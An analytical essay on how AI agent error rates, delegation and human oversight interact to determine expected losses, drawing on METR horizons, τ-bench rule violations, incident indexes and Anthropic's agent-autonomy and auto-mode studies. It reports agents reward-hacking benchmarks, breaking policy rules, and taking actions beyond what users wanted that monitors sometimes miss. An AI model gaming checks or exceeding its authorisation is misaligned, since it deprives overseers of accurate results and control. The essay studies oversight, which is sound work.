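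METR's curve gives a similar result, with β in place of k. Nguyen and Fithian's model offers some further support. When they estimated each system's ability directly, the scores rose along almost the same line as METR's horizons. In their model, a steady rise in ability lowers the odds of failure on any given task by a constant percentage, whatever the relation between length and difficulty. However, when they let a task's difficulty for AI vary freely with its length, they found that difficulty hardly changes between about two and 30 minutes. An agent therefore had to improve much less to go from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to five hours, and its failures on other tasks fell by less during the first step.

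The calculation assumes that failure rates on easy tasks keep falling towards zero, which may be wrong. METR also tested a curve in which at least 0.5% of attempts fail however short the task, inspired by research that found people fail at trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. With that floor and k at 1, the failure rate on the ten-minute task would fall by about half in a year, from about 1.1% to 0.6%, instead of by nine-tenths. Longer horizons would bring almost no improvement after that.

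METR's fitted curves for successive models are also less encouraging. Opus 4.6 had a horizon 12 times as long as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a year earlier. But the estimated failure rate on a five-minute task fell only from about 8% to 5%, because the later curve is flatter (β fell from about 1 to 0.6). The comparison is rough, because METR changed its tasks and fitting method between the two estimates, and the later curve is probably too flat. Still, it suggests that a company should measure failures on short tasks directly instead of inferring them from horizons.

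#### Longer tasks

The failure rate depends on a task's length relative to the horizon, so if people delegate proportionally longer tasks as agents improve, the failure rate per task doesn't fall. An agent working on tasks a tenth as long as its horizon fails about 7% of the time if k is 1, and 16% if k is 0.6, whether its horizon is one hour or 100. If task length doubles every 7.2 months, half as fast as the horizon, the failure rate falls by a factor of about three a year if k is 1 and about two if k is 0.6.

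A constant failure rate per task can mean fewer failures overall. Suppose a company's agent attempts 1,000 one-hour tasks a year and fails on 7% of them, which is 70 failures. Its horizon then grows tenfold, and the company gives it the same amount of work as 100 ten-hour tasks. The agent still fails on 7%, which is now seven failures, but each one affects ten hours of work and may involve more actions that nobody has reviewed. Expected loss falls only if the average loss per failure grows by less than a factor of ten.

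#### Tests and everyday work

Benchmark progress may also overstate progress in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's results with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. One extrapolation gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about 12 and nine minutes. Comparing more closely matched models reduces the gaps to 33 and 41 times.

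A difference in level alone would not affect the halving time, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If growth is generally slower in everyday work, the fastest yearly falls in the table don't apply there. The comparison has limits, some of which Naam discusses in response to critics. Some tasks that staff gave the agents may have been impossible, and the general capability index may not be the best basis for the extrapolations.

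### Consistency and rule-breaking

Two agents can have the same average success rate and still pose different risks. One may always fail on the same 10% of tasks, which its owner can identify and stop assigning to it, while the other may fail on any task one time in ten. Testing the second agent once on a task would miss this weakness 90% of the time, and testing it five times would miss it 59% of the time.

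Rabanser and colleagues tested for such differences in a February 2026 preprint. They evaluated 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, where an agent can change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. A benchmark with that many faulty tasks could not have supported the kind of 99% measurement METR describes.

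Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made some tool calls fail and changed the format of the data. Accuracy rose steadily over 18 months of releases, but an overall reliability score combining consistency, robustness and predictability rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

Consistency was the clearest weakness. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and the newest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones from the same family, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Many agents were also sensitive to harmless rewording of a request, though most coped well with failing tools. Nguyen and Fithian's finding that repeated attempts usually agree is compatible with these results.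 It came from software tasks, many of them very easy or very hard for a given system, and 17% of the sets of attempts still had mixed results.

A company might send a decision to a person only when the agent reports low confidence. The catch rate then depends partly on whether the agent is less confident when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. Newer models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rate. They were generally better at rating wrong answers lower than right ones on τ-bench, but mostly worse at it on GAIA. On work like GAIA's, a review system that relied on these ratings could catch a smaller share of errors even as the agents became more accurate.

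#### Violations and their severity

On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues measured something closer to harmful errors. They used a language model to check the record of each conversation for violations of four rules. The agent had to avoid unauthorised changes, get transaction amounts right, verify the customer's identity and resist attempts to talk it out of company policy. One score is the share of tasks without a violation, and another is the average severity of the violations. Multiplying the violation rate by the average severity gives a measure of expected harm, much like p × S.

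Newer models broke the rules much less often, and the most capable model from each company did best. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. Severe violations were rare in all the leading models, but 26 tasks with five attempts each are too few to estimate how rare they are.

The severity score also compresses large differences. It assigns 0.25 to a minor violation, 0.5 to a moderate one and 1 to a severe one, so a severe violation counts as only four times as bad as a minor one. In the earlier comparison of refunds with supplier payments, one error cost 10,000 times as much as the other. An agent that made fewer small mistakes could improve its score while its expected loss in dollars hardly changed. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average because averaging could hide rare but severe violations.

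### From failed tests to harmful errors

Most benchmark failures, such as unfinished tasks, would do little harm in real use, so the raw error rate is usually much lower than the benchmark failure rate. The two rates fall by the same percentage only if the share of failures that are harmful stays constant.

The harmful share of failures could rise or fall as agents improve. Better agents may break fewer rules when they fail, as the τ-bench results suggest. But they may also give up less often, so that more of their remaining failures are finished work that contains a mistake. Suppose an agent's failure rate falls from 10% to 2%, while the harmful share of those failures rises from 5% to 15%. Failures then fall by 80%, but harmful errors fall by only 40%, from 0.5% of tasks to 0.3%.

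Some successes on benchmarks would also be harmful errors in practice. METR checks its results for "reward hacks", in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without properly doing the task. Software flags suspicious attempts, and several people review them. A company without a similar review might accept such work. METR has also found that agents perform substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

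Trout and colleagues' incident index avoids some of these problems because it counts harm that occurred in real use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents per unit of AI use halved about every ten months. The table gives a similar halving time, seven to 12 months, if horizons double every seven months, as they did over the longer period. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the index is noisy and includes deliberate misuse, and horizons grew faster than their long-run trend in 2025. For real deployments, ten months is a more cautious halving time to use in the growth condition than the four to six months that the latest horizons imply.

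## How fast delegated decisions are growing in number and consequence

If the AI error rate halves every ten months, expected loss per decision rises only if the average severity of errors doubles in less time than that. Nobody publishes a yearly figure for average severity. The volume of AI use is easier to estimate. It grew by a factor of about 4.5 a year from 2023 to 2025, and the revenue of leading AI companies suggests that growth has since sped up. Evidence about stakes is scattered, and most of it comes from Anthropic's measurements of its own products. The closest measure of how fast stakes are growing is the market value of the work people give Anthropic's coding agent, which rose by 27% in about six months.

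### What could count as stakes

The most direct measure is how much money AI agents move. A company can look up how much its payment agent sent last month and how fast the average payment is growing. For the economy as a whole, there are mostly forecasts. Trout and colleagues cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI agents will handle over $15 trillion of purchases between businesses by 2028. They also cite estimates of the 2030 market for agents ranging from about a hundred billion dollars to several trillion.

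Much delegated work involves no payment, so other measures of its stakes are more suitable. One is an agent's permissions, which limit the harm it can do. For an agent that screens applications, the number of people affected matters more. The share of irreversible actions shows how often a mistake would be permanent, and how long an agent works unsupervised shows how many mistakes could build up before anyone checks.

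These measures don't combine into a single series. Adding financial losses to deleted files and delayed patients requires putting a dollar value on the files and the delays. The measures can also move in opposite directions, as when a company lets an agent run for longer but removes its access to live systems. When an agent deletes the right folder, there is no record of how much harm deleting the wrong one would have done.

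No single organisation has enough information to measure this growth, either. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that the company can see each request a customer's agent sends to its models, but cannot reliably link the requests into sessions or tell whether a trade the agent ordered was real or simulated. The customer would know, but has little reason to publish the details, especially after a failure.

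### An index of incidents and use

Trout and colleagues built their indices of AI incidents and AI use to get an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Public data aren't sufficient to calculate an absolute rate, so they set both indices to 1 in 2023 and compared how fast they grew.

The incident index averages four series:

- reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from the news
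- OpenAI's figures on content moderation and on material it reported to a US child-protection centre
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and on material it reported to the same centre
- lawsuits involving generative AI, of which the index counts 173 filed from 2023 to 2025

The usage index averages the number of ChatGPT users, the number of Google Gemini users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on direct access to models. Business spending counts twice because the other series mostly reflect consumer use.

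By 2025 the incident index stood at 3.77 and the usage index at 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to 19.6% of their 2023 level. Each year, incidents roughly doubled while use grew by a factor of about 4.5.

#### The break-even growth in severity

Applied to these figures, the growth condition gives the rate at which severity must grow for loss per use to rise:

break-even growth in severity = 4.5 ÷ 2 = 2.25 times a year

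Total loss has a much lower threshold. Because incidents doubled each year, total loss rose unless average severity at least halved each year.

Suppose 100 incidents in 2023 cost an average of $1,000 each, or $100,000 in total. At these growth rates, there would be 400 incidents in 2025. If the average cost stayed the same, the total would be $400,000, even though each use was about 80% less likely to cause an incident than in 2023. The average cost would have to fall to $250 to bring the total back to $100,000, but it could rise to about $5,000 before the loss per use exceeded its 2023 level.

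Trout and colleagues tested how much their result depends on the choice of data by leaving out one series at a time. Incidents per use in 2025 ranged from 11.2% to 30.9% of the 2023 level. For loss per use to stay constant, average severity would have had to multiply by about 3.0 a year at the low end of that range and 1.8 at the high end. The incident index ranged from 2.54 to 5.94, so average severity would have had to fall by 37% to 59% a year for total loss to stay constant.

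Leaving out two series at a time gave 36 more versions, and incidents per use fell in 35 of them. They rose in the version that left out both the incident database and the lawsuits. That version relies entirely on company disclosures, which are patchy for 2023, and Trout and colleagues attribute the rise partly to the missing data.

Individual pairs of series give a wider range of results. Business spending on direct access to models grew 25-fold over the two years while incidents in the public database only doubled, so average severity would have had to grow about 3.4-fold a year to keep loss per use from falling. In the only pair where both series come from the same company, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 and its daily messages 5.8-fold. The ratio therefore fell by only 12.5%, and a rise of about 14% in average severity would have been enough to raise loss per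 use. Trout and colleagues suggest that OpenAI spent more on detection and so found a larger share of violations, in which case the true rate fell faster. That may be right, but the gap between the pairs shows that the 80% fall depends heavily on what the index counts as an incident and as use.

#### Doubts about the index

Neither index measures exactly what the growth condition requires. Banned accounts and moderation figures mostly reflect deliberate misuse and include harm that the company prevented. The use index includes activity that delegates no decision, such as asking ChatGPT for a recipe. If the delegated share of use doubled each year, delegated decisions grew ninefold a year, and incidents per decision fell faster than the indexes suggest. The threshold for total loss would stay the same, because it depends only on the number of incidents and their average severity.

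Trout and colleagues acknowledge many of the problems with their data. Three yearly figures are too few to establish a trend statistically. News coverage rises with public interest in AI, which inflates the count, but journalists also stop reporting incidents that have become routine. They suspect the second effect is much larger. If so, real incidents grew faster than the database shows and the break-even is too high. Businesses also have reason to hide their failures, and which lawsuits are filed depends on what lawyers think they can win. Counting prevented harm, by contrast, makes incidents look more numerous than they were. Trout and colleagues conclude that use is growing substantially faster than incidents, but make no claim about the absolute level of risk or the sizes of losses.

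The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which built the index and employs the lead author, sells insurance services for AI. It benefits if customers believe that AI agents are risky enough to need insurance and predictable enough for insurers to cover. A falling incident rate and rising losses support both beliefs. But the company published its method, its data choices and the version of the calculation that contradicts its finding, so others can check the result.

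### Growth in use since 2025

The index ends in 2025, but revenue gives a rough idea of growth since then. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. That is about 15-fold over the two years, fairly close to the usage index's 19-fold. In early 2026, revenue grew at an annualised rate of eightfold.

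Part of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the companies' combined revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so this shift raised the combined growth rate even without either company speeding up. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing that fast once it accounts for most of the revenue.

Trout and colleagues considered revenue for their index but rejected it, because many people use AI for free and a subscriber pays the same for one message as for a thousand. Eightfold growth in revenue therefore does not necessarily mean eightfold growth in decisions. If decisions did grow eightfold, and incidents per use kept falling at the earlier rate, incidents would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of doubling. Average severity would then have to fall by more than 70% a year to keep total loss from rising.

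Growth within one company can be much less smooth. Trout and colleagues report that, in their insurance partners' experience, AI use tends to jump when a company moves from a pilot project to everyday operation. They recommend that insurers base premiums on how much a customer uses AI, as well as on its revenue or number of staff.

### What agents are allowed to do

Anthropic's February 2026 study is the most detailed published measurement of what agents do in practice. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a software tool by an agent) from the traffic that customers' agents send to its models. Researchers used Anthropic's model Claude to assess each call from its context, because privacy rules prevented them from reading the data themselves.

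Claude classified 0.8% of the calls as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It classified 73% as having a person involved in some way, and 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

The figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. But a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. People were involved in 67% of calls for complex work, compared with 87% for the simplest tasks. If complex tasks also have more at stake, people are supervising the higher-stakes decisions less closely.

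The 0.8% figure describes single actions, and most tasks contain many. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical session with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has about four user prompts, each followed by about ten agent actions. If 0.8% of those actions were also irreversible and occurred at random, about 27% of sessions would contain at least one. The real share of sessions is probably lower because irreversible actions are likely to cluster, as when an agent sends several customer emails in one session. The sample behind the 0.8% figure also gives most weight to long coding jobs with many repeated file edits, which are usually easy to undo, so the share of irreversible actions could be higher in other fields.

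#### Working time

The February study also measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

At that pace the longest stretches of work would have grown about tenfold in a year, but they became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the new users who doubled the user base by mid-February brought more modest tasks, and that people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Working time is an imperfect measure of delegation, because a faster model can do the same work in fewer minutes. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that it came partly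 from users handing over longer jobs and not only from new models.

Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest kind of task doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff supervised the agent less as it improved, as the argument's fourth premise describes.

#### The value of the work

Anthropic's June follow-up estimated the value of the work, rather than its reversibility, in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model calibrated against real job postings estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace. The average estimated value rose by 27%, and by 43% for sessions that built new software.

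The kind of work also changed. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying it and running automated processes, rose from 14% to 21%. A mistake in operating a live system can affect customers immediately, whereas one in a draft program may do no harm until somebody runs it.

A rise of 27% in six months equals about 1.61-fold growth a year, or a doubling every 17 months. That is well short of the 2.25-fold yearly growth needed for loss per use to rise on the incident index. But a job's price is a poor guide to the cost of an error in it. A freelancer might charge $200 to update a payment system in which a mistake could lose $1 million. Anthropic calls its price estimates coarse and uses them mainly for comparisons over time. The study also leaves out sessions that run without a person, which make up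 a substantial share of activity and are supervised least.

### Wider delegation in 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code's default so that most individual and team users no longer approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check instead reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

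When an agent carries out alone an action that a user used to judge, that action becomes a delegated decision, so the number of delegated decisions can rise without the agent doing any more work. The practical change may be smaller than it sounds, because users were already approving 97% of requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had also written rules giving the agent standing permissions, a share that was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

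The new default could lower expected loss if the automated check catches more errors than users did, as it did in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. If they follow that advice, delegation will grow fastest among lower-stakes decisions.

Anthropic has also handed over much of its own research to Claude. In September it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a rating of how far Claude has automated the company's AI research and development. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. None of the work was fully autonomous. Claude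 itself did the rating, which covers about 15,000 tasks sampled from internal records.

The share of research that Claude leads cannot keep growing at that rate, because it would reach 100% from 26% in less than a fourfold increase, but the number of decisions has no such limit. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August. An automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or more than 20,000. Software that examines completed work flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people reviewed about 50 of them. At that volume, the share of errors caught depends almost entirely on automated checks.

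The delegated research appears to have large effects. METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's findings that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before and, tentatively, that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Still, decisions that affect how quickly and how well a company builds its next models carry higher stakes than most coding work, and an unnoticed mistake could carry over into products that many people use.

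### Known rates and guesses

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use | 2023–2025 | 4.5 times | Includes use that delegates nothing |
| Revenue of frontier AI companies | early 2026 | 8 times | Loosely related to the number of decisions |
| AI incidents | 2023–2025 | 2 times | Mixes mistakes with misuse |
| Value of a coding session | October 2025 – April 2026 | 1.6 times | Price of the work, not the cost of an error |
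| Share of actions that are irreversible | early 2026 | unknown | One measurement, from one company |
| Average loss per error | none | unknown | Nobody publishes it |

Growth in use is the best established of these rates. The usage index still grows at least 3.9-fold a year when any one series is omitted, and revenue has grown similarly. The doubling of incidents is much less certain. Any growth rate for severity is a guess. Trout and colleagues point to rising losses in the largest cases, but a few large cases don't reveal the average loss.

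One guess is that severity grows as fast as the value of coding work, by a factor of 1.6 a year. On the full incident index, the incident rate per use falls by a factor of 2.25 a year, so expected loss per use would fall by about 29% a year (1.6 ÷ 2.25 = 0.71). If the incident rate instead fell as slowly as the comparison of OpenAI's moderation figures with its messages suggests, expected loss per use would rise by about 40% a year. The available data therefore cannot settle whether the expected loss from the average AI decision is rising or falling.

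Total loss is less sensitive to the guess. If incidents doubled each year and average severity grew by a factor of 1.6, total loss would more than triple annually. With incidents doubling, it would fall only if average severity dropped by more than half each year. That could happen if most of the new incidents were trivial, but people have been delegating more valuable tasks and granting wider permissions with them.

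## How people decide what to hand over as errors become rarer

The argument's fourth premise is that people delegate more decisions, and higher-stakes ones, as errors become rarer. They have a reason to, because in a simple comparison of expected losses, an AI system that errs half as often becomes worth using on decisions with twice as much at stake. Whether total expected loss then rises depends on how many decisions become worth delegating and how carefully people keep checking the results.

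### The delegation limit

A company can pay a person c to make a decision, or delegate it and accept an expected loss of p × s, where s is the amount at stake. If the person never errs and the AI costs almost nothing to run, delegating is cheaper whenever p × s is less than c, which means whenever

s < c / p

The *delegation limit*, c/p, is the most that can be at stake in a decision worth delegating, where c is what a person costs per decision and p is the AI's error rate. Halving the error rate doubles the limit. If a person costs $100 per decision, the limit is $10,000 at an error rate of 1% and $100,000 at 0.1%.

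The effect on total loss depends on how many decisions there are at each level of stakes. The table shows two companies that each have 1,000 decisions and pay $100 for each one a person makes. At the first company, stakes are spread evenly between zero and $1 million. At the second, they follow a power law with a tail index of 0.5 and a minimum of $100. Most of its decisions are therefore small, and the number with more than a given amount at stake falls tenfold each time that amount rises a hundredfold.

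| Stakes | Error rate | Limit | Decisions delegated | Expected loss per decision | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1% | $10,000 | 10 | $50 | $500 |
| Even | 0.1% | $100,000 | 100 | $50 | $5,000 |
| Power law | 1% | $10,000 | 900 | $10 | $9,000 |
| Power law | 0.1% | $100,000 | 968 | $3 | $3,100 |

At the first company, the better AI cuts the expected loss on the original ten decisions from $500 to $50, but the 90 newly delegated decisions add $4,950. The second company had already delegated 900 decisions. The better AI cuts the expected loss on those from $9,000 to $900, and the 68 newly delegated decisions add back only about $2,200.

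The rule also caps the expected loss per decision at c, which is $100 here, so the total expected loss cannot exceed $100,000. At the first company, the total peaks at $50,000, when the error rate reaches 0.01% and the limit covers even the $1 million decisions. After that, the total falls along with the error rate. Expected loss per decision can therefore keep rising only if c rises or people delegate beyond the limit.

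### When total loss rises

A small improvement shows what separates the two companies. If the error rate falls by 1%, the loss on decisions already delegated also falls by 1%. The limit rises by about 1%, and each decision that the company newly delegates has an expected loss of almost exactly c. Total loss therefore rises only if

c × number of newly delegated decisions > 1% of the current total loss

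At the first company, where the error rate is 1%, the improvement adds an average of 0.1 decisions, which carry $10 of expected loss, and it saves $5. At the second, it adds an average of 0.5 decisions, which carry $50 of expected loss, and it saves $90.

For any distribution of stakes with density f(s), the total is

L = N × p × ∫ s f(s) ds, from 0 to c/p

Differentiating with respect to p shows that, with s* = c/p as the limit, the loss rises as p falls when

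s*² × f(s*) > ∫ s f(s) ds, from 0 to s*

The left side depends on how many decisions lie just above the limit, and the right side on the stakes of all the decisions below it. Even the second company met this condition when its AI's error rate was above 25%, because its limit was then below $400, where it has many decisions. Its expected loss rose as the AI improved, peaked at $25,000 when the error rate reached 25%, and has fallen since. A company can find out whether it meets the condition by counting its decisions by size.

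### Handing everything over at once

The limit rises gradually because a person costs the same $100 whatever the stakes. Sometimes the benefit of delegating grows with the stakes instead, as it would if an escrow agent charged 0.5% of every payment it checked. If delegating saves a share b of the stakes, it is worthwhile when the expected loss, p × s, is less than the saving, b × s. Since s cancels out, the company should delegate nothing while p is above b and everything once p is below b.

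If the first company's 1,000 decisions were payments it could send through the escrow agent, it would delegate none at an error rate of 0.6%, and its expected loss from delegation would be zero. At 0.4%, it would delegate them all and expect to lose $2 million. Further improvement would reduce the expected loss, to $500,000 at 0.1%. A person's own errors can have the same effect, because they also cost more when more is at stake.

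Expected losses can also jump when users have limited information. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, represents an AI system's knowledge as points scattered along a line of possible tasks. The system answers correctly at those points and interpolates between them, so its errors are largest in the middle of wide gaps. A user who knows only the average error must use the system for every task or for none. The reliability the user requires before adopting the system rises in proportion to the cost of errors, much as in the c/p rule. When the system reaches that level and the user adopts it, the expected loss per task jumps from zero to an amount equal to the full benefit of using the system, then shrinks as the system improves.

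Users also encounter the wide gaps more often than a simple average suggests. Gans compares the line to a bridge with alternating spans of two and eight metres. The average span is five metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length, so the span beneath someone crossing it averages 6.8 metres over the whole distance. Doubling the number of supports halves every span, but the long spans still make up 80% of the length. In the main model, where the points lie at random, users' average error is twice what they would calculate by treating every gap as equally likely.

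A user who can see how reliable the system is on each task avoids the jump by delegating only tasks where the expected error is small enough. Warnings that an answer is uncertain can therefore limit losses even if they don't make the system more accurate. These warnings help only if they are reliable, and agents' confidence ratings have a mixed record.

### Why people delegate beyond the limit

The c/p rule assumes that a company knows the error rate, bears the whole loss and is free not to delegate. Real companies may delegate more than the rule allows because at least one of these assumptions fails.

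People may overestimate reliability. If the first company believes the error rate is 0.1% when it is really 0.2%, it sets its limit at $100,000 instead of $50,000. It then delegates twice as many decisions as it should, and its expected loss is $10,000 instead of $2,500. Experience may not correct the belief quickly, because an agent's record comes from decisions people have already delegated, which usually have less at stake than the ones they are considering next. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) also point out that learning when to delegate by trial and error works less well as stakes rise.

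People may also underestimate reliability, particularly when a lot is at stake. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment by Filiz and colleagues in which 70.8% of participants chose an algorithm's guidance for less serious decisions, but only 50.7% did so for more serious ones. This is evidence against the idea that people raise stakes as fast as errors fall, although no employer was pressing the participants to save time.

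A company will also accept a higher limit when others bear part of the loss. If it bears a tenth of the damage, it will delegate decisions with up to ten times the stakes. At an error rate of 0.1%, the first company's limit would rise from $100,000 to $1 million, and it would delegate all 1,000 decisions. Total expected loss would be $500,000, a hundred times as much as before, and the company would bear $50,000 of it.

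The same conflict exists between workers and employers. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. In the paper's illustrative figures, the worker succeeds on 75% of tasks when working alone, and the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. If the AI succeeds on 65% of tasks, a worker who is bad at spotting AI errors but can do the task for one unit of effort will do it, because delegating would lose the worker 1.4 units through extra failures. If the AI improves to 70%, that loss shrinks to 0.7 units, less than the effort saved, so the worker delegates every task unchecked and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

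The employer in that example loses because it has more at stake than the worker who decides whether to delegate, even though nobody overrates the AI or acts irrationally. In the model, a tiny improvement in the AI can also move a worker from delegating nothing to delegating everything. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the share of work delegated, delegation changes more gradually, but the harmful over-delegation remains. Workers who are good at checking do better with AI in the model, so the effect on a company depends on how well its staff check.

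Competition adds to the cost of refusing to delegate. If a company's rivals answer customers in seconds, and insisting on a human decision would lose it $300 of profit each time, the cost of refusing rises from $100 to $400 per decision and the company's limit becomes four times as high. Some employers create similar pressure internally by judging staff partly on how much they use generative AI, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Qi and Wang.

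#### Decisions that nobody made before

More capable AI can also create decisions that no person would have faced. Herrmann and colleagues call the set of actions available to an agent its "reach". They give the example of high-stakes automated negotiations, which an agent might enter but a person would not. They argue that someone considering delegation should compare the decisions they would face themselves with those the agent would face.

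In one of their examples, two people with the same beliefs, goals and decision rule choose whether to open boxes with random payoffs. One of them can open two extra boxes, which always pay out, and so does better overall without choosing any more skilfully. But greater reach can make matters much worse if it brings much worse options.

For such decisions, the company sets the limit by weighing the expected loss against the profit it hopes to make, rather than against the cost of a person's time. If an agent could negotiate deals worth $1,000 each in profit, the limit would be ten times as high as when delegation saves $100 of labour. The number of decisions would also no longer stay at 1,000, so total loss could rise even under the power law.

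### Checking less as errors become rarer

Because p is the error rate after checks, it can rise while the AI improves. If a system errs on 5% of decisions and reviewers catch 90% of the errors, 0.5% of decisions cause harm. If a better system errs on 1% but reviewers catch only 40% of the errors, 0.6% do. To keep p from rising, reviewers would have to catch at least half of the better system's errors.

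Overloaded reviewers miss errors because they lack time, but checking less can also be a sensible choice. A $2 check that catches 90% of errors reduces the expected loss on a $1,000 decision from $10 to $1 if the raw error rate is 1%. If the raw error rate falls to 0.15%, the check saves only $1.35, which is less than it costs, so a company does better to drop it. Expected loss per decision then rises from $1.00 to $1.50, although the company's total cost, including the check, falls from $3.00 to $1.50.

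Qi and Wang find the same effect in a model of a worker who sets up projects, lets an AI attempt them, and then decides how long to check each one. The worker wants to complete as many successful projects as possible in a fixed number of hours. Suppose setup takes 90 minutes per project and ten minutes of checking catches 63% of errors. If the AI fails on 30% of projects, their formula tells the worker to check each one for about 12 minutes, which leaves errors in 8.9% of projects. If the AI fails on only 10%, the worker does best by not checking at all, which leaves errors in 10%. Compared with the first case, the worker completes 12% more successful projects per hour but also 27% more failed ones.

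This worker judges the AI correctly. Qi and Wang show that if workers overrate the AI enough, making it more capable can reduce the number of successful projects, in some cases below what people would achieve alone. In their model, though, a failed project is worth nothing but causes no further losses. A worker who had to pay for the damage would check for longer.

Employers could pay people to stay vigilant, but the price rises as errors become rarer. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, consider reviewers whose pay depends on the accuracy of the final output. Careful checking changes the outcome fairly often when the AI errs on one item in 20, but when it errs on one in 1,000, a reviewer who approves everything earns almost as much as a careful one. If pay depends linearly on accuracy, the payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in inverse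 proportion to the error rate, which means at least 50-fold in this example. More elaborate schemes based only on accuracy can slow that growth but not stop it.

One proposed way to motivate reviewers is to plant errors deliberately and pay a bonus for finding them. A reviewer's reward then depends on how often the employer plants errors rather than how often the AI makes them. This works only if reviewers cannot tell planted errors from natural ones. Naito notes that human inspectors also miss a disproportionate share of rare errors, so motivation is only part of the problem.

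#### How many errors people catch

Few organisations have measured how often people catch AI agents' errors. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked with its coding agent, and the researchers replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Even so, a company that relied on approvals like these would stop very few errors.

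Using their model, Huang and colleagues estimate a similarly low figure, about 9%, for the share of AI errors caught by one clinician reading chest X-rays. The clinician matched the expert diagnosis in 17 of 38 cases alone and 15 with AI help, while the AI matched it in 14. Reading with AI took about a third less time. The two-case difference between reading alone and reading with AI could easily be chance, and they present the calculation as an illustration of how to fit their model to data.

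Better displays may not make people much more accurate when they check an agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People who reviewed the standard record of its steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but hardly changed their final accuracy.

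If people catch so few errors, replacing them with an automated check can lower p. The check in Anthropic's study blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Raising the share blocked from 13.6% to 89% cuts the share that gets through from 86% to 11%, which lowers p as much as making the agent err about one-eighth as often. The check did somewhat less well in an earlier test on real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17% of 52 agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In those misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

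An automated check can also give false confidence. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that if the AI doing the work and the AI checking it have the same weaknesses, more errors can get through while the share of work that appears to have been checked stays the same.
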